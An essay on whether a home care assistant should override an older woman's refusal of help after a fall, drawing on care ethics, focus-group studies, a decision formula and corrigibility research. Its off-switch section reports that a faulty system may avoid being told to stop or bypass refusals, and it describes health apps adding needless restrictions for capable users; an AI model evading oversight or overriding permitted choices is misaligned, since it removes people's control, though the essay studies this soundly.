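Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill rejected it for adults in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person's own good is a reason to advise or plead with them, but never a sufficient reason to force them. In his example, if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, the choice is his. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

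The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general position in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism, which he defended, allows others to interfere with a dangerous choice only if it is not voluntary enough, for instance because of ignorance, confusion, drink or pressure. It also allows temporary interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism allows interference even with an informed and fully voluntary choice. Feinberg doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs.

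| Her capacity to refuse | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Warn her, then accept her decision | Override her if the likely benefit to her is large enough |
| Absent | Override her if that protects her, interfering as little as possible | The same |
| Unknown | Interfere for long enough to find out | Find out if there is time, but call anyway if the danger is serious |

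The two positions disagree most sharply when she clearly has the capacity to decide. Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013), argues that people often choose poor means to their own ends. A woman who wants above all to stay in her own home might refuse the brain scan that would let her stay there. But she might also know that she nearly lost the house because of her last hospital visit. To override her on Conly's grounds, the assistant would have to be right about both her priorities and the medical risk, and it usually knows less about both than she does.

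When a person lacks the capacity to decide, both positions permit an emergency call, but neither requires one in every case. If a woman who is confused every evening has slid gently to the floor and her daughter is asleep upstairs, waking the daughter protects the woman as well as an ambulance would. The person's earlier wishes still matter.

Soft paternalism is least definite when the person's capacity is unknown, because Feinberg allows temporary interference to find out but doesn't specify how much. Asking the person some questions is clearly allowed, but sending strangers to the door to ask them may not be.

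### The argument for autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, argue that a care robot should normally put its user's autonomy above her safety. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion for frail older people living alone. Their framework has six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that autonomy should usually prevail over the other five when they conflict.

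They start from the premise that an older person is still an adult. A forgetful 45-year-old with a bad leg has the right to make mistakes, so forgetfulness and frailty can't take that right away from an 82-year-old. Only an impairment that affects her ability to decide could.

Sorell and Draper accept that a threat to life can outweigh autonomy, but they argue that most risks lead to harm that people can survive and may reasonably accept. Someone might prefer a week of bruises to a life spent sitting down. Sorell and Draper concede that a fall that would be minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for interfering to stay high, because safety rules that were cautious enough would leave an older person with no real choices.

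On their view, the user may even decide what counts as an emergency, so a fall is not necessarily one if the woman who fell thinks she can cope. The robot should not normally report on her to outsiders. If a pipe floods the bathroom, the robot can turn off the water and ask her, rather than a relative, what to do next.

They allow some exceptions. A robot should refuse an order to drop its user from a balcony, because it normally couldn't tell whether the user was competent to make the request. They also write that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes, but don't say when.

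The kitchen case falls into that gap. Sorell and Draper's threshold depends on how bad the harm would be, but they don't say how likely it has to be. A woman with no symptoms after a blow to the head faces a small chance of a very bad outcome, and their argument doesn't settle whether that meets the threshold. They also assume a user with nearly full cognitive functioning, but the assistant may be unsure whether she has it.

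### What older people and carers thought

The ACCOMPANY project tested these ideas in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that the 123 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers, such as relatives, and 38 professional carers. The groups discussed four invented cases, including one about refusing help after a fall.

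Louis is 75, lives with a robot and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with its help. Recently he couldn't, and he lay in the cold for several hours. He developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. Louis doesn't want them rushing round each time, because he can usually manage.

The older people generally thought that a householder's wishes should prevail, even when others disapproved. But they were uncomfortable with letting Louis program the robot never to call for help, and this was also the predominant view in the carers' groups. Many participants found it wrong for a robot to be in the room with an injured man and do nothing.

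The groups usually compromised by giving Louis time to get up before the robot called anyone. One Dutch professional suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Louis might also be allowed to have the robot alert someone other than his daughters-in-law, but he would have to choose someone. The groups did not agree on when a fall becomes serious enough to override his refusal.

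The professionals were less willing than the others to let the older person make the final decision. One British carer would have told Louis that he had to accept the alert, at a minimum, to keep receiving support at home. A carer may set terms for her own work, but if Louis agreed because he feared losing his home, he wouldn't be choosing very freely.

These discussions are good evidence about what many people would accept as a default setting, but weaker evidence about the woman in the kitchen. Louis gave the robot a standing order, and his last bad fall had already shown what could go wrong with it, whereas the woman is awake, talking and refusing help for this particular fall. Participants who wanted a safety net for a man stuck on the floor might have answered differently about a woman who had explained why she wanted to be left alone. A majority view also can't show that a person who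 disagrees with it has lost the right to refuse.

### The case for safety first

Protecting a person's future autonomy is not a good enough reason to override her refusal if she is capable of deciding. Death and severe brain injury would end her ability to choose, and Sorell and Draper themselves point out that sudden medical emergencies disrupt the exercise of autonomy. But the same argument would justify blocking her access to the stairs, since a fall could kill her.

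The modest version of the sliding scale rests on a better argument for safety. Wrongly leaving her without help could kill her, so the assistant should be cautious about accepting a doubtful refusal. This argument is much weaker once she has shown that she understands the danger.

The interests of other people also count. Because Louis spent hours on the floor, his daughters-in-law had to care for him for several days. Sorell and Draper consider whether people who depend heavily on carers should have less freedom to take risks, but think it is normally up to the carers to prove that they should. That seems right for a single fall. The work an injury might create for a relative is a reason for the woman to reconsider, and the assistant can mention it once, but it doesn't make the relative's preference decisive.

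Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed staff, residents and others at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. One caregiver said that some residents who wanted to walk back alone couldn't judge the danger, and that in such cases "safety comes first". This view is close to soft paternalism because it rests on the resident's inability to assess the risk.

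### Dignity of risk

The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from work with people whom others tend to overprotect. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, used it in a 1972 article to argue that overprotection can be humiliating and denies people the ordinary risks through which they live and grow. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, cite later writers who use the idea to argue that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to choose and to take reasonable risks.

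Dignity of risk adds to the usual argument about capacity by giving a reason to leave a person as much of the choice as she can handle. A capacity test gives a yes or no for each decision, and if she fails it, others may also make all the related decisions for her. But a woman who can't weigh the danger of a brain bleed may still be able to choose which neighbour comes, or whether she waits on the floor or in her chair.

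But a person has to know about a risk to choose it. The woman who says she is in bed while lying on the kitchen floor isn't choosing to accept the danger of a long lie, so leaving her there would do little to respect her dignity.

### Choosing with other people

Mill's man at the bridge is alone with a stranger. Philosophers of relational autonomy, such as those in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), think such examples leave out most of how people decide. People form their values and make their choices among relatives, friends and carers, who can support their judgment or undermine it.

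On this view, the assistant should consider the reasons for a refusal. If she says no because her son will use the fall as a reason to sell the house, her choice is partly a response to his power over her. The assistant could offer to contact a nurse without telling the son. If she then accepts, it has given her a better option without overriding her refusal. If she still refuses, it has better evidence that she doesn't want help. It could also offer to ring a friend so that she can talk it over.

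The ACCOMPANY groups also preferred persuasion and compromise to force, but many doubted that a robot could negotiate as a human carer does. Some worried that a machine that never tires could wear a person down.

Zhong and Schmiedel's study shows how the relational approach can work in an institution, and why it is harder to apply in a private home. The study had 23 participants: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In 30- to 45-minute interviews, they described what mattered at each stage of the robot's task and chose the three most important values from 14 cards. Two focus groups followed. Participants mentioned safety more often than autonomy, perhaps because autonomy came up mainly when someone refused therapy.

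All the groups agreed that a refusal of therapy should stand. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first, and the staff wanted to know about any refusal so they could step in. If a resident insists on walking back alone, Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, accept the decision and then notify the staff.

In a nursing home, that is a modest compromise, because the staff are nearby and already responsible for the resident. For a woman at home who has said "don't call anyone", accepting her decision and then telling her son about it would override her refusal while appearing to respect it. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend asking for consent before sharing health information when a resident seems unwell, which suits a private home better. The study involved one nursing home and a robot still being designed, and it did not examine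 emergencies.

### Can she simply send the crew away?

Many people who would never force treatment on the woman would still call an ambulance for her. They might argue that the call brings someone who can examine her, which the assistant can't do, without treating her or taking her anywhere. If she has capacity, she can tell the crew to leave and will have lost half an hour, but if she lacks it, the call may save her life. Feinberg's case for temporary interference seems to allow such a call.

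The argument is strong when she is confused and may be injured. Calling for help is a much smaller intrusion than carrying her to hospital, but the argument doesn't establish that it is a small one, because several of its effects will remain after the crew has left.

If she can't reach the door or won't open it, the crew may ask the police to break it down. In England and Wales, police may enter a home without a warrant to save life or limb, although the High Court held in *Syed v DPP* (2010) that concern for someone's welfare is not enough. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) that police may enter without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. An assistant that reports "possible head injury, seems confused" could therefore give police grounds to break down the door. She would be left with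 a broken lock at three in the morning and, if she has reason to fear the police, perhaps more serious harm.

Calling an ambulance may also cost the patient money. The NHS doesn't charge patients for an emergency ambulance, but American services commonly do, and some charge for attending even if the patient stays at home. An assistant may therefore be wrong to tell her "it can't hurt to have someone look".

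A person who refuses help can send an ambulance crew away, but she can't undo a message that the system has already sent to her son or another emergency contact. If she fears being moved into care, that message may be the worst part of the incident for her, even if the crew agrees that she is fine.

She may also find it hard to make the crew leave, even though she still has a legal right to refuse. They come because a system has raised doubts about her, and she has to satisfy them while frightened, tired and perhaps in pain. She has some reason to worry, since clinicians often misjudge capacity and ambulance staff are less confident about leaving older people with head injuries at home.

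Another problem with the argument is that she said not to call anyone. If she had refused only to go to hospital, a visit might respect her decision. But if she has capacity, her refusal already covers the call, and the assistant isn't entitled to ignore it just because she could refuse again later.

So the argument works best for doubtful refusals, and its strength depends on how the help would arrive. A quiet visit from someone with a key, at no charge and without a message to the family, might be a small intrusion. The assistant should need much stronger evidence before risking a large one, such as a police officer breaking down the door with a battering ram.

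### Does a machine have less standing than a nurse?

A nurse who overrides a patient's refusal has examined the patient, can reconsider when the patient objects, and can lose her job over the decision. Few of these things are true of an assistant, so people might reasonably allow it less authority. Psychologists have tested whether people do allow it less.

For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose main worries about robots included autonomy and trust. They then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. Each participant read a story in which a doctor orders a human nurse or an advanced robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. The nurse either obeys or respects the patient's refusal.

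People approved more of nurses, human or robot, who respected the refusal. They judged a robot nurse that used force more harshly than a human nurse who did. This difference persisted when the story described the robot as competent, when the patient later died of something unrelated, and when machines ran the whole chain of command. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* summarises the result more bluntly, saying that people accepted forced medication by the human nurse but not by the robot.

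People seem to object to some machine decisions but not others, a pattern that *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* calls an "asymmetry effect." The paper points out that people accept a robot's decision to disobey an order when doing so protects a patient's autonomy.

A later set of eight experiments with 5,837 participants looked at an AI or human doctor deciding about life support, mostly for unconscious patients. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues found that people approved less of withdrawing life support when the AI made the decision, or even just recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive, and in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection at the patient's request. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself partly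 explained the effect.

These results could support either calling an ambulance for the woman in the kitchen or respecting her refusal. Calling one aims to keep her alive, which people seemed to accept from a machine as readily as from a human. But it also goes against her wishes, and people judged robots more harshly for doing that. Forced medication, however, is far more invasive than a phone call. The ACCOMPANY groups objected to robots coercing people, but still wanted one to call for help for Louis after a serious fall.

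*Ethics 4.0* used a scenario somewhat closer to the woman's, in which a patient refuses medication and a human or robot carer explains the consequences without using force. Nobody appears to have run the more useful experiment, in which a neighbour, a nurse or a home assistant calls for help after the same refusal.

Public opinion can't settle who has the right to override her refusal, but the reasons behind that opinion matter. An assistant that can't examine her or explain its judgment should be slower than a nurse to conclude that she lacks capacity. If it is still unsure, those limits are also a reason to ask a person who can speak to her to decide, ideally before anyone is sent to her. A better assistant's judgment might deserve more trust, but someone would still have to answer for its mistakes.

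### When protection suits one person and restricts another

Interviews by Meng, Chen and colleagues (not the team that built the robot dog) suggest that designers would go wrong if they used diagnosis to decide how much a refusal counts, with strong protection for users who have dementia and freedom for everyone else.

Researchers studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used health apps, chatbots for medical questions, memory training or companionship. The impairment was mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of them for 35 to 55 minutes and relied on doctors or relatives to describe how the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, used the systems.

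The systems protected users by limiting what they would answer, sending people to a doctor, requiring a relative's approval or interrupting long conversations. Doctors, relatives and some users valued these measures. One man with mild impairment trusted a chatbot more because it wouldn't diagnose his dizziness.

But almost all the mildly impaired people also found some of the protections restrictive or tiring. A 60-year-old man couldn't change the time of a reminder without a relative's face scan. The man with the dizziness said he was an adult and should have his dignity, yet the system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. A woman complained that extra steps and compulsory helpers had turned tasks she could manage alone into a burden.

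Complaints were much rarer among people with more severe impairment. One man with moderate impairment said the limited answers would once have made him angry but now suited him. Others may no longer have been able to object, or their carers may have been pressing the buttons for them. Meng, Chen and colleagues therefore warn that an absence of complaints does not prove the protections work.

The study relied on people's memories of everyday use, where a delay rarely threatens anyone's life, so it can't show how much protection someone needs after a fall. It does give a reason to judge the woman by what she understands tonight, and to ask for her views on family involvement while she can still give them. If her dementia later becomes severe and she stops objecting to the assistant's calls, her silence won't show that she now agrees with them.

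## A rule for deciding, with numbers

After asking its questions, the assistant has uncertain estimates of how likely the woman is to be in danger and how likely she is to be capable of refusing help. A short formula can combine these estimates into a decision. To use it, designers have to put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, and anyone can then check what follows from those numbers. The formula can't settle the ethical disagreements.

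### Deriving the rule

The rule needs six quantities:

- e is the chance of a serious emergency.
- c is the chance that the refusal is capable.
- H is the harm that help would prevent in an emergency.
- F is the cost of a needless call.
- A is the wrong of overriding a capable refusal.
- w, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to harm that a capable person chose to risk.

The woman may or may not have an emergency, and she may or may not be capable, which makes four possible situations. If we assume for now that her capacity doesn't depend on whether there is an emergency, we can get the chance of each situation by multiplying the chances of its two parts.

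| Situation | Chance | Cost of not calling | Cost of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, not capable | e(1 − c) | H | 0 |
| Emergency, capable | ec | wH | A |
| No emergency, not capable | (1 − e)(1 − c) | 0 | F |
| No emergency, capable | (1 − e)c | 0 | F + A |

Multiplying each cost by its chance and adding up the columns gives the expected cost of each choice. The assistant should call if not calling would cost more:

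eH[(1 − c) + wc] > F(1 − e) + Ac

H covers only the harm that help would prevent. If a bleed would kill her whether or not the assistant called an ambulance, her death does not count toward H.

For someone who certainly can't decide (c = 0), the formula reduces to a threshold that doctors already use. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor who can't test any further should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Benefit is what treatment does for a patient who has the disease, and harm is what it does to one who doesn't. In the notation above, the threshold is 1/(1 + H/F). The terms A and w extend it to people who have refused help.

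### The kitchen case

This example uses e = 0.10, H = 100, F = 2 and A = 5. The values are invented, and only their proportions matter. With these values, one serious preventable injury is as bad as 50 needless calls, or as 20 overridden refusals by capable people.

| c | w | Cost of not calling | Cost of calling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 5.8 | Don't call |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 3.8 | Call |
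| 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 5.8 | Call |
| 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 3.8 | Call |

With w = 0, the soft paternalist's position, the decision depends on how capable she seems. With w = 1, the assistant calls in both cases, and would call even if it were certain she was capable.

With w = 0, the two choices cost the same when

c = [eH − F(1 − e)] / (eH + A)

For the kitchen case, this break-even value is 0.55, so the assistant calls if it thinks the probability that she can decide for herself is lower than that. If the chance of an emergency rises to 0.30, the break-even value rises to 0.82, so the assistant has to be more confident that she can decide before it accepts her refusal. If the chance of an emergency is below about 0.02, the assistant shouldn't call even if she clearly can't decide. The chance is well below that when the only evidence is an unconfirmed alarm from a detector that gives false alarms daily.

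### The sliding scale again

The rising break-even value is the sliding scale that Appelbaum, Buchanan and Brock defended. Opinion about it is still divided. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found 41 publications that argued for or against it, and 22 of them were in favour.

Some doctors already work this way. Several psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* said they set a higher threshold for capacity when a decision is riskier. In one psychiatrist's case, an assessor had found a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder incapable of deciding what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that some foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and the psychiatrist found her capable.

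The formula would handle that case more openly. The therapist's finding would lower e and leave c unchanged. A home assistant's log could record "probably capable, but the danger was too high" instead of "lacked capacity". This would answer the complaint that the sliding scale hides paternalism, but it wouldn't show that the paternalism is justified. If e = 0.30 and c = 0.7, the formula favours calling by 9 to 4.9, whereas an English court applying the balance of probabilities would treat the woman as capable.

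The scale also has no upper limit. If H were 2,000 instead of 100, the break-even value in the kitchen case would be 0.97, and the assistant would override almost everyone. A designer who imagines a bad enough outcome can justify nearly any call, even with w = 0. One remedy is a fixed ceiling, such as never overriding a refusal when c is above 0.9. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems in general. It scores deference to people separately from task success and ranks it strictly higher, so no amount of success can make up for disobedience.

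### Where the formula goes wrong

#### One injury changes both numbers

Multiplying e by 1 − c is correct only if danger and incapacity are unrelated. A blow to the head can cause both, so the product understates how often they occur together. In Dubucs and colleagues' study, 4.4% of patients had a significant bleed and 12.9% were acutely confused. If the two were unrelated, 0.57% of patients would have had both, but 1.5% did.

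The gap was wider in a Turkish emergency department. *Validating the falls decision rule* (Kudu, Altun and colleagues, 2025) followed 800 people aged 65 or over who had come in after a fall, whether or not they had hit their heads. About 37% of those with an important bleed had been disoriented, compared with 5% of the others. Multiplying the overall rates of important bleeds and disorientation would put both in 0.4% of patients, but about 2.3% had both. These figures are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size, because confusion and disorientation are not the same as incapacity.

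The remedy is to use two values of c in the formula. On the left, c should be the chance that she is capable if there is an emergency, and on the right, the overall chance that she is capable. Suppose she is 80% likely to be capable overall, but only 40% likely if she is seriously hurt. The harm from not calling then rises from 2 to 6, just above the 5.8 from calling, so the rule now favors calling.

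However, two-thirds of the patients with a bleed in Dubucs and colleagues' study were not acutely confused. Anyone who chooses w = 0 has to accept that an assistant would go along with the refusals of many people like them, and that a few would be badly hurt as a result.

#### Counting the same danger twice

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that if a disease is defined by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, that outcome can be counted twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. This mistake is easy to make in the kitchen case, where "emergency" might mean a bleed inside the skull or a death from one. Only about one in seven of Dubucs's patients with a bleed died of it. A designer who combined the chance of a bleed with the harm of a death would therefore overstate the danger about sevenfold, even if an ambulance could have saved everyone who died.

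#### No common unit

H is an injury and A is a wrong done to someone, and no common unit measures both. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* shows that in a simple decision to treat or not, the separate values don't matter as long as they lead to the same threshold. So someone has to say how many overridden refusals are as bad as one preventable injury, but not what an overridden refusal is worth in itself. That number can change whether the assistant calls. With c = 0.4 and w = 0, it calls if A is 5 but not if A is 11.

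The user is the natural person to ask about A. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much gets a threshold twice as high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to find such thresholds by having people weigh the harms intuitively. A woman who dreads hospital could reasonably have a higher A than her neighbour, and a different A for each person the assistant might call.

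#### Estimates that are too confident

The formula assumes that estimates are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 10 of every 100 cases given a 10% chance of an emergency turn out to be emergencies. Nobody has shown that a home assistant can produce such estimates, and a small error can change the decision. With c = 0.4 and w = 0, calling is the better choice if e is 10% but not if it is 6%, and no existing device could reliably tell those two apart after one conversation. Designers would have to test calibration on real cases before relying on the formula's output.

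### Options between calling and doing nothing

So far the assistant has had only two choices. Suppose it can also ring a neighbour who has a key. Say that a needless visit from the neighbour costs 0.5, that overriding a capable refusal in this way is a wrong of 2, and that the neighbour would prevent 70% of the harm an ambulance would. With e = 0.10 and w = 0, the expected costs are:

| c | Do nothing | Ring the neighbour | Call an ambulance |
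|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.65 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.85 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 3.05 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3.25 | 2.8 |

The neighbour is the best choice in the two middle rows, including the case with c = 0.4, where an ambulance was best under the simpler formula. A milder option is most useful when the assistant is unsure. If the woman would rather see a paramedic than have her neighbour find her on the floor, the numbers for those options change, and the ranking may change too.

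#### What another question is worth

The assistant can also wait two minutes and ask a new question. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors make the same choice using two thresholds. They do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and investigate further if it is in between.

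Suppose a capable person answers the new question clearly 90% of the time, and someone who isn't capable does so 30% of the time. Start with e = 0.10 and c = 0.4, where the expected harm is 3.8 from calling an ambulance at once and 6 from doing nothing. A clear answer raises c to 0.67, above the break-even value of 0.55, so the assistant accepts the refusal. An unclear answer lowers c to 0.09, so it calls an ambulance. Asking before deciding lowers the expected harm to about 2.8, about 1 less than calling at once.

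That saving has to be weighed against the harm done by the delay. On these numbers, calling at once becomes the better choice only if a two-minute delay would destroy nearly a quarter of the benefit of help. That is unlikely for a slow bleed in the skull. In Dubucs and colleagues' study, the median patient reached hospital two hours after the fall, then waited more than two and a half hours for a scan. But for someone who can't breathe, a two-minute delay could destroy far more than a quarter of the benefit.

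If e is 0.30, the same question doesn't help. A clear answer still raises c only to 0.67, and she would now need 0.82, so the assistant would call regardless of her answer. It should either call without asking or ask something that could also change its estimate of the danger, such as whether she can stand up.

### Two models of obeying a fallible person

Computer scientists have studied the more general problem of how a machine that is trying to help someone should decide whether to follow that person's orders. Much of this work is about keeping powerful AI systems under human control, but its assumptions partly fit the kitchen case.

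#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is, while the person knows.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user approves the 60% of bookings that are good for her, which are worth 30 on average, and rejects the rest. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If people always choose what is best for them, asking is never worse than acting without asking, however confident the assistant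 is.

People make mistakes, so the paper also works out what waiting is worth when they do. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how closely the person's choices follow what is good for them. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when the person chooses almost at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

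In the kitchen example, the proposed action is the call, and "don't call anyone" is the off switch. The model gives the robot reason to listen to the woman if she knows her own situation, and less reason if a head injury has made her answers unreliable. But her refusal counts only as evidence about what is good for her. The model has no term for A, the wrong of overriding someone who was entitled to refuse, so a robot that was sure an ambulance would benefit her would have no principled reason to respect her refusal.

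Later replies show how much the result depends on its assumptions. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, which makes booking at once worth 40 and asking first worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because the assistant mishears it or she isn't being frank, booking without asking becomes the better choice. In the same way, an assistant already confident that a user needs help could dismiss her refusal because of a small chance that it is misleading.

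Neth also separates listening from deferring. An assistant that defers does what the person says, while one that only listens can hear the answer and then ignore it. The rule in this section only requires listening, so how well it protects the person depends on the values its designers chose.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person has all the information the machine has. In its example, a user knows which version of an operating system is running, and an assistant can see which version some file-deleting code works on. If the assistant always asks the user before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the newer version, and runs code for the older version without asking because that code does little damage if it fails, the average payoff is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational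 person shouldn't always make the final decision when the machine has information they lack. But the paper also proves that the person can safely decide alone if the machine can tell them everything it has observed. That is a good reason to tell the woman about the danger before interpreting her refusal.

The original game also lasts only one round and has no penalty for asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot would be useless if it asked permission before picking up every mug. They also show that over several rounds, a robot told to switch off may stay on, because it has learned only that its last proposal was bad, and it might still have a better one. Their remedy is to let the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the conversation. The same answer would let the woman in the kitchen turn down an ambulance but still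 hear the assistant's next suggestion.

#### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then acts on that estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying.

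The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations, robots that considered some irrelevant things obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that left out things that mattered to the person obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient one. A robot will never follow an order that makes no sense under any preference it can represent.

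The assistant in the kitchen is likely to fail in this way. If its model of the woman includes her health but not her fear of losing her home, it can explain her refusal only as a mistake. It would then treat a well-founded fear as confusion, lower c and call.

Milli's team concludes that until such models improve, robots should err on the side of obedience. The team suggests that a robot obey every order for an initial period while checking how often it would have chosen differently. If the robot would often have done so, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. A woman who falls twice a year gives too few orders in emergencies for this to work, but an assistant could run the check on her everyday refusals, such as when she turns down a reminder or a suggestion to ring the doctor.

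Obeying the person is a safer default in these simulations than in a real emergency at home, where a single wrong decision can be fatal. The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random and follow a constant pattern, but a concussion changes how someone decides just when they need to decide about getting help.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case estimates?

An assistant could calculate e and c again each time, or it could follow rules fixed in advance. For example, it might call for help if she hit her head and can't say what happened, accept her refusal if she gives a consistent account and gets up, and otherwise ask something new in two minutes.

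Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows why a fixed rule can be safer than letting a system decide whether to obey a stop order. In one example, a programming error gives the system the wrong goal 10% of the time. If a faulty system can decide for itself, it ignores the order, and the losses are so large that nothing the user does can make the system worth having. If the programmers hard-code it to stop when told, the user can get an average benefit of 0.9. But a faulty system may then avoid situations in which anyone can tell it to stop. An assistant that must obey refusals therefore also needs a rule that it must ask before calling for help. Otherwise, it could get around a refusal by never giving the person a chance to refuse.

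Medicine has fixed rules of this kind. The Falls Decision Rule, which Kudu and colleagues tested, lets an older person who has fallen go without a brain scan only if they remember the fall, didn't hit their head, have no new neurological signs and are not too frail. Anyone can check whether a doctor followed it. The rule recommended a scan for 48 of the 49 people with an important bleed, but also for 511 of the 751 people without one. An assistant that used such a rule to call ambulances would call far too many, but it could reasonably use the rule to decide when to ask more questions. A voice assistant can ask about only some of the items, and the people in the study had already come to hospital.

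Predictability also helps the user. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that a robot designed to help people reach their own goals would make binding commitments about how it will respond, because people plan better when they know what to expect. A woman who knows that admitting to a bruise won't bring an ambulance has less reason to lie about it, but she may not mention a headache if she knows the assistant will call an ambulance for it.

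Estimates can account for details that no rule anticipated, such as a retired nurse's precise description of her own symptoms, but they can also hide value judgments. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people chose the option that favoured autonomy in 46% of high-stakes scenarios, while the newest models in three of the families tested never chose it in about 80 trials each. If designers leave the whole decision to a language model, the result may be close to w = 1 even though nobody chose that value.

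The formula is probably more useful to designers in advance than to an assistant during an emergency. Designers could apply it to a few dozen typical situations, using a range of plausible values for each quantity. If nearly all the values lead to the same action, designers could make that action a fixed rule. Otherwise, the assistant could ask again or bring in a person. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly recommends, for stop requests in general, specifying the circumstances in which a system must comply instead of demanding the same response everywhere. The assistant could still misjudge which situation it was in, but an auditor could then tell whether that judgment or the rule was at fault. Under fixed rules, the retired nurse may get the same questions as everyone else, and the assistant may sometimes call for help when a better judge would not have.

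## Whom to call, in what order, and what the user agreed to beforehand

If an assistant decides that it can't simply accept a refusal, it must choose whom to involve. For the woman in the kitchen, a visit from a neighbour with a key is very different from a visit from a police officer, and she may mind her son hearing about the fall more than either. Alarm services have long experience of making this choice, and much of what they do would suit an assistant, although their written procedures contain surprisingly little about users who refuse.

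### From asking again to calling the police

The table gives one possible order, from the least intrusive step to the most. Nobody has tested the table's waiting times with an assistant, so they are only starting points.

| Step | When to take it | How long to wait | What others learn | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Her answer is unclear, or something has changed | 20 seconds if she is silent and still, minutes if she is talking | Nothing | Treat her silence as a possible emergency |
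| Offer smaller help | She refuses an ambulance but is still on the floor | Ten minutes, if she isn't getting worse | Nothing | Ring her chosen contact |
| Ring her chosen contact | She agrees, or her capacity is in doubt | One minute of ringing | That she has fallen and needs someone | Leave a message and move on at once |
| Ring a neighbour or monitoring centre | Her contact doesn't answer, or she prefers this | One to three minutes for an answer, ten for a neighbour to arrive | Neighbour: that she needs someone. Centre: what happened and her medical notes | Ring a clinician, or an ambulance if she may be hurt |
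| Put a clinician on the line | It is unclear whether she is hurt or able to decide | Five minutes | Her symptoms, medicines and reasons for refusing | Call an ambulance if she seems confused and may be hurt |
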